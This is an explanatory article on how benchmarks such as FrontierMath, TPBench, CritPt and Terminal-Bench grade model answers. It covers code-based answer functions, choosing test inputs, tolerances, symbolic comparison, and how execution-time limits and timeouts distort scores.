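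Human markers also disagree with one another. Three people marked 1,151 of the structured questions, most of them worth one or two marks, and all three gave the same mark on only 76.7%. A language-model judge's measured accuracy on such questions therefore depends partly on whose marks the evaluator treats as correct.

Some problems should not be marked by whether the answer is equivalent to a reference. Omni-MATH has 54 problems that ask for an estimate, which the original contests scored by how close it was to the exact answer. One asks how many numbers up to a million have a certain property. GPT-5 answered 143,498, and the exact count is 130,348. The contest's formula gives this estimate 18.44 points out of 20, but Omni-Judge marked it wrong because the numbers differ.

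Luong and colleagues avoided many of these difficulties by rewriting problems before any model saw them. They specified degrees in questions about angles, replaced yes/no questions, which a model can guess, and asked for a sum instead of a long list of numbers. The answer to one original problem was "All powers of 2 and all odd numbers", which a model could express in many ways. The rewritten problem asks how many such numbers there are from 2 to 2,000. Even a string comparison can grade the new answer, 1009, but a model that finds the right numbers and then miscounts them gets no credit.

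## Asking for the final answer as code

When a problem's answer is a formula, a benchmark can ask the model to write it as a function in code instead of as text. Code is less ambiguous than mathematical notation. In a written answer, 1/2x could mean $\frac{x}{2}$ or $\frac{1}{2x}$, whereas `x/2` and `1/(2*x)` each have one meaning in Python. Code also makes equivalence easier to check, because a grader can compare the values of the model's formula and the reference at a few inputs instead of proving the two equal. However, a model can lose the point through a programming error, and a wrong formula passes if it matches the reference at every input the grader tries.

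### A function with no parameters

FrontierMath is a set of 338 very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, which corrected many of them in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* covers the 43 hardest problems, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* covers the other 295. Both use the same prompt.

The prompt gives the problem and the type of the answer, which is often an integer or a SymPy object. The model can reason and run Python code before it submits an answer. To submit, it calls a separate tool with the code for a function named `answer`. The function must take no parameters, print nothing, contain no comments and return an object of the stated type. The grader runs the function and gives one point for a correct result and zero for a wrong or missing answer. A model that has used 660,000 tokens must submit in its next message, which should reduce the number of missing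 answers.

A function is useful even when the answer is a single number, because the model can leave the last calculation to the computer. If the answer is $2^{521}-1$, the model can return `2**521 - 1` instead of writing out 157 digits. It could also submit a program that searches for the answer by brute force, as long as the search finishes within the time limit.

When an answer has no parameters to vary, the grader checks only one value, so a wrong method that happens to produce it passes. The answers therefore need to be hard to guess. Zhu and colleagues point out that physics calculations often end in 0, 1/2 or $\pi$ whatever the details of the system. For CritPt they chose quantities with less familiar values, such as large integers and decimals with many digits.

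### A function compared at test inputs

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, borrowed their method from programming competitions. Their 57 problems range from undergraduate exercises to single steps of a research paper. Each comes with a signature, a line of code that fixes the function's name and the order and types of its inputs. The model first solves the problem symbolically, then converts its final formula into Python. The grader extracts the model's function and the expert's, runs both on the same inputs and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences.

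The researchers also considered putting numerical test cases in the prompt, which would have made the problems long and tested arithmetic, and multiple choice, which would have made guessing easier. They also tried having a language model, GPT-4o, grade whole solutions. It gave its top grade to 1,070 solutions, but 190 of these (18%) failed the numerical check, even though the grading prompt included the result of that check. Chung and colleagues found that GPT-4o often misjudged whether two complicated expressions were equivalent. Some of the 190 may have had a correct formula but faulty code, in which case GPT-4o was right about the physics.

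GPT-4o was a mid-range model even in early 2025, and newer judges are much better at recognising equivalent answers, as GPT-5 mini's results on Omni-MATH show. The case for asking for code instead of using a judge is therefore weaker than it was then. Running a function is still cheaper than calling a judge, though, and a person can check exactly why it failed.

### The photon-scattering example

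One of TPBench's undergraduate problems concerns a photon of energy $E$ that hits an electron at rest and scatters at an angle $\theta$. The model has to find the photon's new angular frequency $\omega$. The function takes five inputs: $E$, the electron's mass $m$, the angle, the speed of light $c$ and the reduced Planck constant $\hbar$. The expert's formula is

$$\omega=\frac{1}{\dfrac{\hbar}{E}+\dfrac{\hbar}{mc^2}(1-\cos\theta)} .$$

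A model might equally well arrive at

$$\omega=\frac{E\,mc^2}{\hbar\,\bigl(mc^2+E(1-\cos\theta)\bigr)},$$

which a string comparison would reject. The table evaluates both formulas with $m=c=\hbar=1$, along with two wrong ones. The first wrong formula ignores the electron's recoil and gives $\omega=E/\hbar$. The second has $\sin^2\theta$ where the expert's formula has $1-\cos\theta$.

| $E$ | $\theta$ | Expert's formula | Rearranged formula | Wrong: no recoil | Wrong: $\sin^2\theta$ |
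|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 60° | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 180° | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two correct formulas agree in every row. At zero angle the photon loses no energy, so the two wrong formulas agree with them too, and a grader that tested only this angle would accept all four. Adding a test at 90° would reject the formula without recoil but not the one with $\sin^2\theta$, because $\sin^2\theta$ and $1-\cos\theta$ both equal 1 there. The test at 60° rejects both wrong formulas.

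Setting the constants to 1 makes the arithmetic easy but hides other mistakes. A formula with $\hbar/(mc)$ in place of $\hbar/(mc^2)$ would pass every row of the table. With $c=2$, $E=1$ and $\theta=90°$, the correct value is 0.8, but this formula gives 0.67. Equal inputs also hide the error when a function takes its inputs in the wrong order. Giving every input a different, unremarkable value is safer.

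Extreme inputs can cause the opposite error. At $E=0$, the expert's code divides by zero and crashes, while the rearranged formula returns 0. The grader could then reject a correct answer, depending on how it handles the crash. Chung and colleagues vary the inputs over different ranges but avoid values where the calculation becomes unstable.

The number of inputs needed to tell two formulas apart depends on the kind of formula. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree $d$ or less, can agree at no more than $d$ inputs, so $d+1$ inputs are enough if rounding doesn't interfere. No fixed number is enough for every function, but different functions rarely agree at inputs drawn at random from a sensible range.

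The best way to check a set of test inputs is to put deliberate errors in the reference solution. The problem's author can flip a sign, drop a factor of two, change a power or swap two inputs, and run each altered version through the grader. If one passes, the author needs to add an input that makes it fail. This takes a few minutes per problem and doesn't require running the model being tested.

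### CritPt's three kinds of check

CritPt also receives its answers as functions, after the formatting turn described earlier. The grader finds the code block, filters out unsafe operations and runs the function in an isolated environment. It then applies one of three checks, depending on the type of answer.

If the answer is a number, the grader compares it with the reference within a tolerance the problem's author set. Zhu and colleagues made these tolerances generous to allow for each problem's sensitivity to numerical or physical approximations. For exact results, the default is agreement to 12 significant digits, which leaves some room for rounding errors because Python floats hold about 16. If the answer is $\sqrt2$, a function that returns `math.sqrt(2)` passes, but one that returns `1.4142136` fails.

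If the answer is a formula, the grader first tries SymPy's equivalence test, then algebraic simplification. Where these were not enough, the researchers wrote extra routines for that expression.

Some formulas are too complicated for SymPy to simplify reliably, or have too many equivalent forms. For these, CritPt asks for a function that computes values, and the grader runs it on test cases chosen by physicists, including edge cases.

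A symbolic check may reject a correct answer because it fails to show that two formulas are equal, whereas a numerical check can accept a wrong answer if the formulas differ only at inputs it didn't test. A grader could run both and send disagreements to a person.

A loose tolerance can also let a wrong formula pass when its values differ from the correct ones at the test inputs. In CritPt's quantum example, the fidelity is close to 1 when the gate error rate $p$ is small. At $p=0.1$ the correct formula gives 0.9914, while the formula for a simpler circuit, from an earlier part of the same problem, gives 0.9975. These values differ by 0.6%, so a numerical check with a 1% tolerance would accept the simpler circuit's formula as the answer. Comparing the infidelity, which is 1 minus the fidelity, would expose the error, since the values are 0.0086 and 0.0025. CritPt avoids the problem by checking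 this answer symbolically.

### Functions that don't run

Many submissions can fail before the grader compares any values. These are the likeliest faults, with the photon problem as the example where it fits:

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No code block | the response ends with a typeset formula | a submission tool, or a second turn for the code |
| Two code blocks | a first draft, then a corrected version | a rule in the prompt that the last block counts |
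| Wrong function name | `omega` instead of `omega_scattered` | a template with the name filled in |
| No returned value | the function prints the frequency | a template that ends with a return line |
| Wrong return type | the text "0.5" instead of the number | the type stated in the prompt |
| Forbidden library | `import mpmath` where only four others are allowed | a list of libraries in the prompt |
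| Changed library | `np.Inf`, which NumPy 2 no longer accepts | version numbers in the prompt |
| Undefined constant | `hbar` in the formula, `h_bar` in the signature | a trial run before submission |

FrontierMath's submission tool removes the first two faults because the model submits only code. TPBench's prompt requires a marked Python block but doesn't limit the response to one. CritPt's template supplies the function name and the return line.

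The available libraries also vary between benchmarks. Epoch AI lists eight with their version numbers, including mpmath, which does high-precision arithmetic. EnvCommons lists only four for CritPt's grader: math, NumPy, SymPy and SciPy. Code that works for one benchmark can therefore fail on another even if its mathematics is correct.

SymPy treats a plain symbol $p$ and a $p$ declared to be positive as different variables. If a model declares its own positive $p$ inside the function, subtracting the reference answer leaves an expression in two variables that look the same when printed but never cancel. Zhu and colleagues' grader handles some conflicts between SymPy's object types, but this case is worth testing in any new grader.

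TPBench marks a function as incorrect if it crashes, but its software also classifies the error. Evaluators should count these errors for each model, just as they should count text answers that can't be parsed. If one model's functions crash on 8% of problems and another's on 1%, a gap of a few points between their scores may be due more to how the models write code than to how well they do physics.

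CritPt makes this harder because its reference answers are private, and the grading server returns the overall accuracy and information about timeouts, not a verdict for each problem. Evaluators can still find most of the faults in the table without the reference answers, by running each stored function themselves with the same four libraries and checking that it returns an object of the right type. EnvCommons also includes the one published problem with its answer, so users can test the whole procedure on a known case.

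### Correct answers that give different numbers

Units are a risk when the grader compares bare numbers. TPBench either specifies natural units ($c=\hbar=1$) or passes the constants in as inputs so that the function works in any consistent system. Code that ignores the inputs and hard-codes the speed of light in metres per second will fail when the test uses $c=1$. TPBench's prompt forbids constants defined outside the function, which should discourage this.

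Angles need a unit too. The published signature for the photon problem defines $c$, $m$ and $\hbar$ in a comment but leaves the unit of $\theta$ to convention. Python's cosine function takes radians. If a model assumed $\theta$ was in degrees and wrote code to convert it to radians, its function would match the expert's at zero angle and at almost no other angle.

Roots and angles can also have more than one reasonable value. In Python, `(-8)**(1/3)` gives the complex number $1+1.73i$, although most people would take the cube root of $-8$ to be $-2$. A model with the right formula on paper can therefore fail on negative inputs, which TPBench includes where they make sense. The angles $-90°$ and $270°$ describe the same direction but differ as numbers, so the problem writer can state the range of the angle or ask for its sine and cosine instead. One of TPBench's research-level problems, on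 particle production in an expanding universe, requires only the magnitude of a complex coefficient, so the phase doesn't matter.

Rounding can separate two correct formulas as well. Suppose the photon problem asked for the increase in wavelength, which is proportional to $1-\cos\theta$. This equals $2\sin^2(\theta/2)$, but at $\theta=10^{-4}$ radians Python computes

$$1-\cos\theta \approx 4.99999997\times10^{-9}, \qquad 2\sin^2(\theta/2)\approx 4.999999996\times10^{-9}.$$

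The second value is accurate, but the first has lost about half its digits because $\cos\theta$ is so close to 1 that the subtraction cancels the leading digits. The two values differ by about five parts in a billion, so a comparison to 12 significant digits would fail. If the expert had written the first formula, the grader would reject the more accurate answer. Authors can avoid this by testing at moderate angles or by computing the reference values with extra precision.

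Some mismatches that look like convention problems are real mistakes by the model. On a TPBench problem about supersymmetry, a theoretical symmetry between two families of particles, all the leading models left out a minus sign. Chung and colleagues think the models recalled the standard result from the literature, which usually follows a different sign convention from the one stated in the problem. A similar thing happened with a factor of $1/\sqrt2$ in another problem. It is fair to mark such an answer wrong when the problem states its convention, but without that statement the same code would be acceptable. A numerical check would reject the code either way, so problem writers should reread any problem that every model fails.

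### Answers with several parts

According to EnvCommons, CritPt's functions can return single numbers and formulas, but also lists of coefficients, sets of tuples, and pairs that combine a formula with a multiple-choice letter. CritPt compares answers with several parts one part at a time and gives the point only if every part is correct.

This rule makes guessing harder. When Zhu and colleagues needed a yes/no question, they combined several related ones into a single problem. A model that guesses five independent yes/no answers has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right, compared with 1 in 2 for a single question.

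However, it also multiplies the grader's mistakes. If the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct parts, independently of one another, it will reject

$$1-0.98^5\approx 9.6\%$$

of fully correct answers with five parts. The order of the parts can cause similar trouble. A list of two energies fails if the model gives the higher one first and the problem didn't specify an order. Sets have no order but need care with decimals. In Python, `{0.1 + 0.2}` and `{0.3}` are different sets, because the sum comes out as 0.30000000000000004. The grader has to pair up the members and compare each pair within a tolerance.

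All-or-nothing marking suits a benchmark meant to show whether a model can finish a problem. It is a poor guide to how close the model came, so benchmark authors should record the result for each part even if they publish only the total. These records would also reveal any part that nearly every model gets wrong while getting the others right, which often means the reference or instructions for that part are faulty.

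### Models that can run their code

FrontierMath lets the model run Python before it submits its answer. TPBench's main results come from models that wrote their functions without running them. CritPt tested both setups, and a code interpreter raised GPT-5's average score from 5.7% to 10.6%. Adding web search raised it to 12.6%.

On the published quantum problem, GPT-5 failed all five attempts without code and solved four of five with it. The physicist who wrote the problem explained that it takes a program to follow how gate errors spread through the circuit and to count the harmful combinations. Without one, the models invented the numbers they needed. Here the interpreter clearly improved the calculation itself. (With web search added, GPT-5 solved only two of five, but a difference that small could be chance.)

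Code execution can also raise a score by letting a model fix coding errors, such as a missing import or a misspelt variable, before it submits its function. An evaluator can estimate the size of this effect by counting how many functions crash when the model writes them without tools. If 3% crash, repairing them can add at most three percentage points, and any larger gain must come from better answers.

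Older models didn't always benefit from tools. Chung and colleagues asked models to split their calculations into small steps and check each one with SymPy. This caught a few mistakes on easy problems, but more often it interrupted the reasoning and made the results worse. On hard problems, the models had trouble finding steps that SymPy could check.

Although making models check every step with code did not help, the same researchers describe a well-defined calculation where code helped a great deal. The task was to find the leading real term of a complicated expression for small $k$. The terms in $k^2$ cancel, so the answer is $\frac{793}{180}a^4k^4$. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini usually stopped expanding at $k^2$ and got the wrong answer. When the prompt told them to write and run SymPy code, models could produce a program that gave the right result.

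Models have improved greatly since then, with and without tools. In Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, which uses the original problems and no tools, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in November 2026, at 35.7%. On the revised CritPt v2, models can run code in an offline environment. Artificial Analysis made a harder version of it by removing 30 of the 70 problems, which seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts, so each of those models must have scored at least 43% on the full set. Running code probably explains some of the difference from 35.7%, but the problems also changed, so the two figures don't measure the effect of tools.

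Without tools, a model must work through the whole calculation in text and then write working code at the first attempt, so the score is a better test of whether it can derive a result by reasoning alone. With tools, the score measures whether the model can turn a problem into a computation and judge the result, which is closer to how physicists work and more useful to someone choosing a research assistant. A leaderboard that mixes the two kinds of score would favour models that had an interpreter.

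### Answers that don't reduce to numbers

Comparing values works only if the correct answer has definite values. Chung and colleagues list several kinds of result in theoretical physics that lack definite values or have too many equivalent forms. These results include tensor expressions (formulas for arrays of quantities that transform together when the coordinates change), expressions containing derivatives or integrals of unspecified fields, and metrics, which describe the geometry of a spacetime.

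A metric shows the difficulty well. The spacetime around a non-rotating black hole of mass $M$ is unique, but physicists write it in many coordinate systems. In units where $G=c=1$, two common expressions for the part that governs the rate of clocks are

$$1-\frac{2M}{r}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\left(\frac{1-M/2\rho}{1+M/2\rho}\right)^2 .$$

With $M=1$, the first expression gives 0.5 at $r=4$ and the second gives 0.60 at $\rho=4$. Both are correct, because $r$ and $\rho$ label the same place with different numbers. The point $r=4$ corresponds to $\rho\approx2.91$, where the second expression also gives 0.5. A grader that substituted 4 into both expressions would reject a correct answer.

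Derivatives cause a similar problem. In mechanics, $\frac12\dot x^2$ and $-\frac12x\ddot x$ lead to the same equation of motion because they differ only by the time derivative of $\frac12x\dot x$. But for $x=\sin t$ at $t=0$, the first is 0.5 and the second is 0. A grader would have to know which differences have no physical meaning before comparing such answers.

TPBench excludes problems whose final answers contain tensors, derivatives or integrals, though these can appear in the working. Each final answer must be an algebraic expression. The researchers have set aside some of the excluded problems for testing more general graders in future.

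The alternative is to ask for a number or an ordinary function that follows from the complicated object. For the black hole, that could be the area of its horizon, $16\pi M^2$, which is the same in every coordinate system. If the answer is a differential equation, the problem writer can fix its form and ask only for the coefficients. Some of CritPt's answers are lists of coefficients, a format that would suit this. For a tensor, the writer can specify the coordinates and ask for one component.

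These substitutes make grading possible but test less. A model could give the correct horizon area without being able to derive the metric, and one component of a tensor can be right when the others are wrong. An author who needs a substitute should choose one that depends on as much of the full result as possible, such as a component that doesn't vanish in any of the common special cases.

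## Setting execution-time limits and handling timeouts

A grader that runs code needs a time limit. FrontierMath, TPBench and CritPt all stop an answer function after 30 seconds. A function that needs 31 seconds therefore scores the same as one with a wrong formula, even if it would have passed on a slightly faster machine.

### Where limits apply

Time limits also apply to the model's work, to the grader's comparison of answers, and sometimes to a whole task. Whole-task limits are typical of Terminal-Bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model completes tasks by typing commands in a terminal.

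| Limit on | Example | What a timeout can mean |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted answer function | 30 seconds in FrontierMath, TPBench and CritPt | endless loop, or correct but slow code |
| Each tool call while the model works | 30 seconds in FrontierMath | the model needs a cheaper calculation |
| The symbolic comparison | often 5 seconds | the grader could not decide |
| The grading server | an error for a whole batch in CritPt | busy server, or slow submissions |
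| The whole task | 8 hours in Terminal-Bench 4.0 | slow model, slow provider or slow machine |

TPBench and CritPt both set time limits of 30 seconds, but the limits may cover different amounts of work. Chung and colleagues apply TPBench's limit to each execution of a function, so a function that the grader runs on ten inputs can take up to 300 seconds in total. Zhu and colleagues describe CritPt's limit as applying to each answer. If that includes all the test cases, an answer with ten cases has an average of three seconds for each. CritPt also limits memory. For heavy calculations, the physicist who wrote the problem can raise the default time or memory limit but can't lower either.

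The time limit on tool calls affects which answers a model can find. In FrontierMath, Epoch AI gives each Python call 30 seconds, and variables don't carry over between calls. To do a 50-second calculation, the model has to split it up and copy printed results from one call to the next, which uses some of its million tokens. It can then submit a function that just returns the final value, because FrontierMath's answer functions take no inputs, so the time limit on the answer function should rarely matter. That limit matters more in TPBench, where the model doesn't know the test inputs and the function has to do its whole calculation during grading.

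### Arguments for and against a limit

Chung and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both give endless loops, which a model can write by accident, as a reason for their time limits. For example, a function might refine an estimate until two successive values differ by less than $10^{-20}$. Near 1, Python's standard floating-point numbers are about $2\times10^{-16}$ apart, so the estimate may alternate between two neighbouring values forever. Without a limit, that function would hold up the whole evaluation.

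A limit also caps the total time grading takes. Five attempts at each of 70 problems give 350 functions. Running each function once, one after another, takes at most 2.9 hours with a 30-second limit but could take 58 hours with a ten-minute limit.

Some evaluators also use time limits to prevent brute force, in which a program tries every possibility instead of using the mathematics the problem is meant to test. The exact limit often makes little difference. A program that can check every subset of 28 objects in 30 seconds needs two minutes for 30 objects and about 35 hours for 40. A problem writer can therefore block brute force far more effectively by choosing a larger case than by shortening the limit.

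The main objection to a time limit is that it fails correct but slow answers. A model may leave an integral in its formula and have the function evaluate it numerically, while the expert found a closed form. Both functions return the same values, but the model's may take a thousand times longer. If the benchmark is meant to test physics, failing the slower function is a false negative.

One response is to state the time limit in advance, as Epoch AI does in its prompt. The prompt also describes the kind of machine that will run the code ("typical commodity hardware" from 2025), so a slow function fails a stated requirement. CritPt's higher limits for heavy problems also work well if the expert foresees that a problem is heavy. But neither approach helps with a function that is fast enough on one ordinary machine and too slow on another.

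A longer limit also adds less computing time than the 58-hour figure suggests, because only the functions that would have timed out use the extra time. If 14 of the 350 functions time out at 30 seconds, raising the limit to two minutes adds at most 21 minutes of computing. There is therefore little reason to keep a limit so short that correct answers nearly reach it.

### Why the same code passes on one machine and fails on another

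Suppose a correct function takes 24 seconds on the machine that the evaluator used to choose the limit. On a machine 1.3 times slower, it takes

$$24\times1.3=31.2\ \text{seconds}$$

and fails. Any machine more than 1.25 times slower would fail it, and two ordinary servers can easily differ by that much.

Load can have the same effect on a single machine, because CritPt's limit applies to wall-clock time, which includes waiting. If two functions that each need 20 seconds of computing share one processor core, both take about 40 seconds and time out. Running more jobs in parallel to speed up grading may therefore lower the score.

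Processor time counts only the seconds that the processor spends on the function. Some mathematical software uses it to set time limits. Wolfram's documentation, for example, defines the *TimeConstraint* option in seconds of processor time. In Wolfram's simplification functions, the limit applies to each transformation of each part of an expression, so the total time can be much longer than the limit.

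A limit on processor time removes most of the effect of waiting, but the 24-second function still fails on the slower machine. The limit also penalises code that uses several cores, since ten seconds on four cores count as 40 seconds of processor time. A function waiting for something that never arrives uses almost no processor time and could run forever, so an evaluator who limits processor time also needs a longer wall-clock limit.

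The number of cores also affects whether code finishes within a wall-clock limit. NumPy can spread large matrix calculations over several cores, so a function that takes five seconds on a 16-core workstation may take more than 30 in a container (an isolated environment with a fixed share of the machine) that has only one. When a machine runs short of memory, it may move data to disk, which is much slower, and the grader then records a timeout although the cause was memory.

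Libraries affect speed as well as whether code runs. A newer version of SymPy may simplify an expression differently and take much more or less time. SymPy also handles very large integers faster when gmpy2 is installed, so the same number-theory code can slow down on a server without it, even if the function never mentions gmpy2. Epoch AI's fixed list of versions, which includes gmpy2, protects against these differences.

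### The cost of three borderline answers

A few slow answers can move a score by more than the gap between two models. Take a test with 70 problems, and suppose that three of a model's correct answers run so close to the limit that each times out half the time. If the timeouts are independent, the average loss and its standard deviation are

$$\frac{3\times0.5}{70}\approx2.1\ \text{points},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{3\times0.5\times0.5}}{70}\approx1.2\ \text{points}.$$

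These are the possible results of grading the same 70 answers once:

| Answers lost | Probability | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 4.3 |

In practice, the timeouts may not be independent, because a busy server slows all three functions at once. In the extreme case, all three pass or all three fail. The average loss is still 2.1 points, but the standard deviation rises to 2.1 points.

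Averaging five independent gradings reduces the standard deviation from 1.2 to about 0.6 points, but the average loss stays at 2.1 points. The results would look consistent and still be too low. Comparing the model on the same server with one that writes faster code doesn't remove the error either, because the faster model would lose nothing.

### When a symbolic comparison times out

A grader can also run out of time after the model has given a readable answer. SymPy can take a very long time to simplify the difference between two formulas, and even evaluating a single answer can use too much time or memory. For example, evaluating $10^{10^{10}}$ in full means building an integer with ten billion digits. If the reference answer is the same expression, comparing the two as strings first avoids this problem.

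Graders commonly mark an answer wrong when the comparison times out, although a timeout doesn't show that the answer is wrong. *MathRubric*, the documentation for a grader based on Math-Verify, specifies a score of 0.0 when verification takes longer than five seconds. A wrong answer also gets 0.0, so an evaluator can't tell the two apart from the scores alone. The grader records the timeout only as a debug-level log message, which most software hides by default, and issues a warning only if verification exceeds a hard limit of 120 seconds.

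The default time limit differs between graders that use the same library. CAMEL-AI's wrapper around Math-Verify allows 30 seconds. If a comparison takes 12 seconds, this wrapper may accept a correct answer that a grader with a limit under 12 seconds scores as zero. Timeouts probably affect mostly long, unsimplified formulas, so they can lower some models' scores more than others'.

According to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalTimeoutError* documentation, an evaluation example that exceeds its time limit also scores zero, but the software attaches an error label with the number of seconds, so the evaluator can count timeouts separately. The limits are much longer because they cover a whole example. They are typically 60 to 300 seconds when a program grades a single response and 300 to 600 seconds when a language model does. The documentation suggests raising the limit if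 a benchmark times out often.

Turning the limit off is unsafe. Math-Verify's timer uses an operating-system alarm that crashes outside a program's main thread. The developers of verl, a library for training language models, avoided the crash by disabling all of Math-Verify's timeouts. MaxwellJryao, in *[reward] fix*, reports that grading could then hang indefinitely on complex or adversarial outputs, and proposes restoring the limit by running comparisons in separate processes. An evaluator who adds Math-Verify to a parallel system should therefore test it with an expression known to be slow, and check that the grader stops the comparison and continues with the next answer.

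Ideally, the comparison would return a third result, "undecided", which the grader could pass to another method. When the answers are formulas, evaluating both at a few ordinary inputs is usually enough to tell whether they are equivalent, and it takes well under a second. An LLM judge or a person can grade the remaining cases.

### CritPt's grading server

According to Artificial Analysis' *API Documentation (Free API)*, the server for CritPt v2 returns the accuracy for each batch, the number and share of submissions whose grading timed out, and the number that failed because of a "judge error". The judge is part of the grading server and need not be a language model. A judge error may come from the model's response or from an intermittent fault, and the documentation says evaluators may retry it.

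These numbers can be used to calculate the most that the failures could have lowered the score. Suppose the server reports 25 correct answers out of 70, three timeouts and one judge error. If it counts all four failures as wrong, the score is 35.7%. If all four had been judged properly, the score would have been at most 29/70, or 41.4%. The true loss is probably smaller, because some of the four answers are likely to be wrong anyway.

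The evaluator can't regrade only the four, because the server accepts only complete batches and doesn't identify the failures. By default, it also allows only ten requests in 24 hours. Five attempts per problem use five requests, leaving five to resubmit each batch once.

If a batch is graded twice, and problem 5 times out the first time and problem 9 the second, the server may report 25 correct answers both times even though the model solved 26. Averaging the two scores doesn't correct this. When the submitted code gives the same values on every run, a timeout can lower the score but not raise it, so the higher of the two scores is closer to the truth. Using the higher score is fair only if every model is graded the same number of times.

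The server can also fail for the whole batch. Error 504 means the evaluation timed out, and error 502 means the grading system returned an invalid response. Neither error gives an accuracy, so the evaluator should submit the same batch again rather than record a zero.

#### Retrying code and retrying the model

Rerunning stored code after a timeout only gives the grader another chance to finish checking the answer the model already gave. Asking the model for a new response gives it another attempt at the problem. If a model with a 40% chance of solving a problem gets a new attempt after every timeout, its score partly reflects how many attempts it had.

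Retrying a request is justified when the model's provider failed before returning a response. Artificial Analysis retries such requests up to 30 times, manually reviews any question that fails every time, and doesn't publish results that persistent failures have distorted. Retries can still introduce a small bias. If a provider's connection tends to break on long responses, retrying favours shorter ones.

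Leaving out the problems that fail is simpler, but it changes the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500, it could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Limits on whole tasks

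Scientific benchmarks increasingly give models long tasks instead of single questions. Terminal-Bench-Science is a set of 70 research workflows, such as simulations, statistical analyses and image reconstruction. The model works as an agent, choosing and running one command after another, and task-specific tests then check the files it produces. At the launch in August 2026, Terminal-Bench reported a top score of 30.0%, for Claude Opus 5. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* page has since listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%, each plus or minus about three points.

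When Artificial Analysis runs this benchmark, the agent can take up to 1,000 steps, each task has the time limit set by its authors, and each shell command stops after 30 seconds. The agent can still run longer calculations, but it has to start them in the background and check on them later. If it waits 25 seconds between checks, an hour-long simulation uses 144 of its 1,000 steps. An agent that doesn't realise it needs to run a long simulation in the background may keep restarting one that can't finish in 30 seconds. The score therefore depends partly on how well the model manages long-running jobs, which is reasonable to test in a research assistant but is a different skill from knowing how to set up the simulation.

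An agent that times out can still pass. In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs reported in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the tests run even after the agent's time has expired, so an agent that had already saved a correct result passes. If the tests themselves time out, Artificial Analysis counts this as a failure on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the tests could be slow for reasons unrelated to the agent's work.

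Published results on the same benchmark can use very different time limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, *Motif 3* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) allows two hours per task, or the task's own limit if that is longer, while *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) allows five hours per attempt. *LongHorizon-Harness* compares its agent with a baseline under the same settings, which is fair, but it also compares the agent with the official leaderboard, where the limits may be shorter.

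Terminal-Bench's organisers treat time limits as a question of fairness. On the *Submitting to the Leaderboard* page, they tell entrants to use the default limits for both the agent and the tests. In September 2025 they withdrew the score of an agent called OB-1, which had seemed to qualify for first place. Its developer had set a limit of 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allowed five. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit on 75 tasks, shortened it on three and left two unchanged. The developer reran the agent with the correct limits, and it took first place again. Only this second run could show that the extra time had not decided the ranking.

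### Anthropic's experiment on computing resources

The best measurement of how much such settings matter comes from coding. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, a 2026 post, describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing-resource settings. The strictest stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the task's recommended resources, and the most generous had no cap. The model, tasks and surrounding software stayed the same.

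| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in score from the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points |

Increasing resources to three times the recommended level reduced the error rate by 3.7 points but hardly changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. For the same reason, counting every timeout as a lost correct answer would be wrong.

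Above that level, the score rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so more than two points must have come from something else, even if every avoided error became a success. Anthropic attributes them to approaches that work only with plenty of resources. In one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis libraries, which used up the memory before they had written any code. Others wrote the necessary mathematics with Python's standard library and needed much less memory, so the allowance determined which approach could succeed.

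The effect varies a lot between benchmarks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, giving the model five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. An answer function that evaluates one formula usually needs far less memory than either kind of coding task, so the six-point difference is a poor estimate of how much a 30-second limit lowers scores on TPBench or CritPt. Most of the evidence is also about memory rather than time. Anthropic notes that time limits matter in some configurations and that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's servers, but it didn't measure either effect.

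Terminal-Bench has since changed its own limits. Terminal-Bench (2026) found that eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 didn't allow enough resources for at least one valid solution, sometimes the reference solution itself, to finish consistently. For version 4.0, the organisers ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then chose settings that didn't affect the final scores. They set an eight-hour limit for every task. Leading models rarely or never reach it, though Terminal-Bench notes that Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes timed out. That model used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

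### A procedure for answer functions

The same calibration is much cheaper for answer functions, because the evaluator can rerun stored code without paying for new responses. The evaluator should first run each reference solution on every test input, using the grading machine and the usual number of parallel jobs, and record the slowest time. If any reference solution comes close to the limit, the limit is too short.

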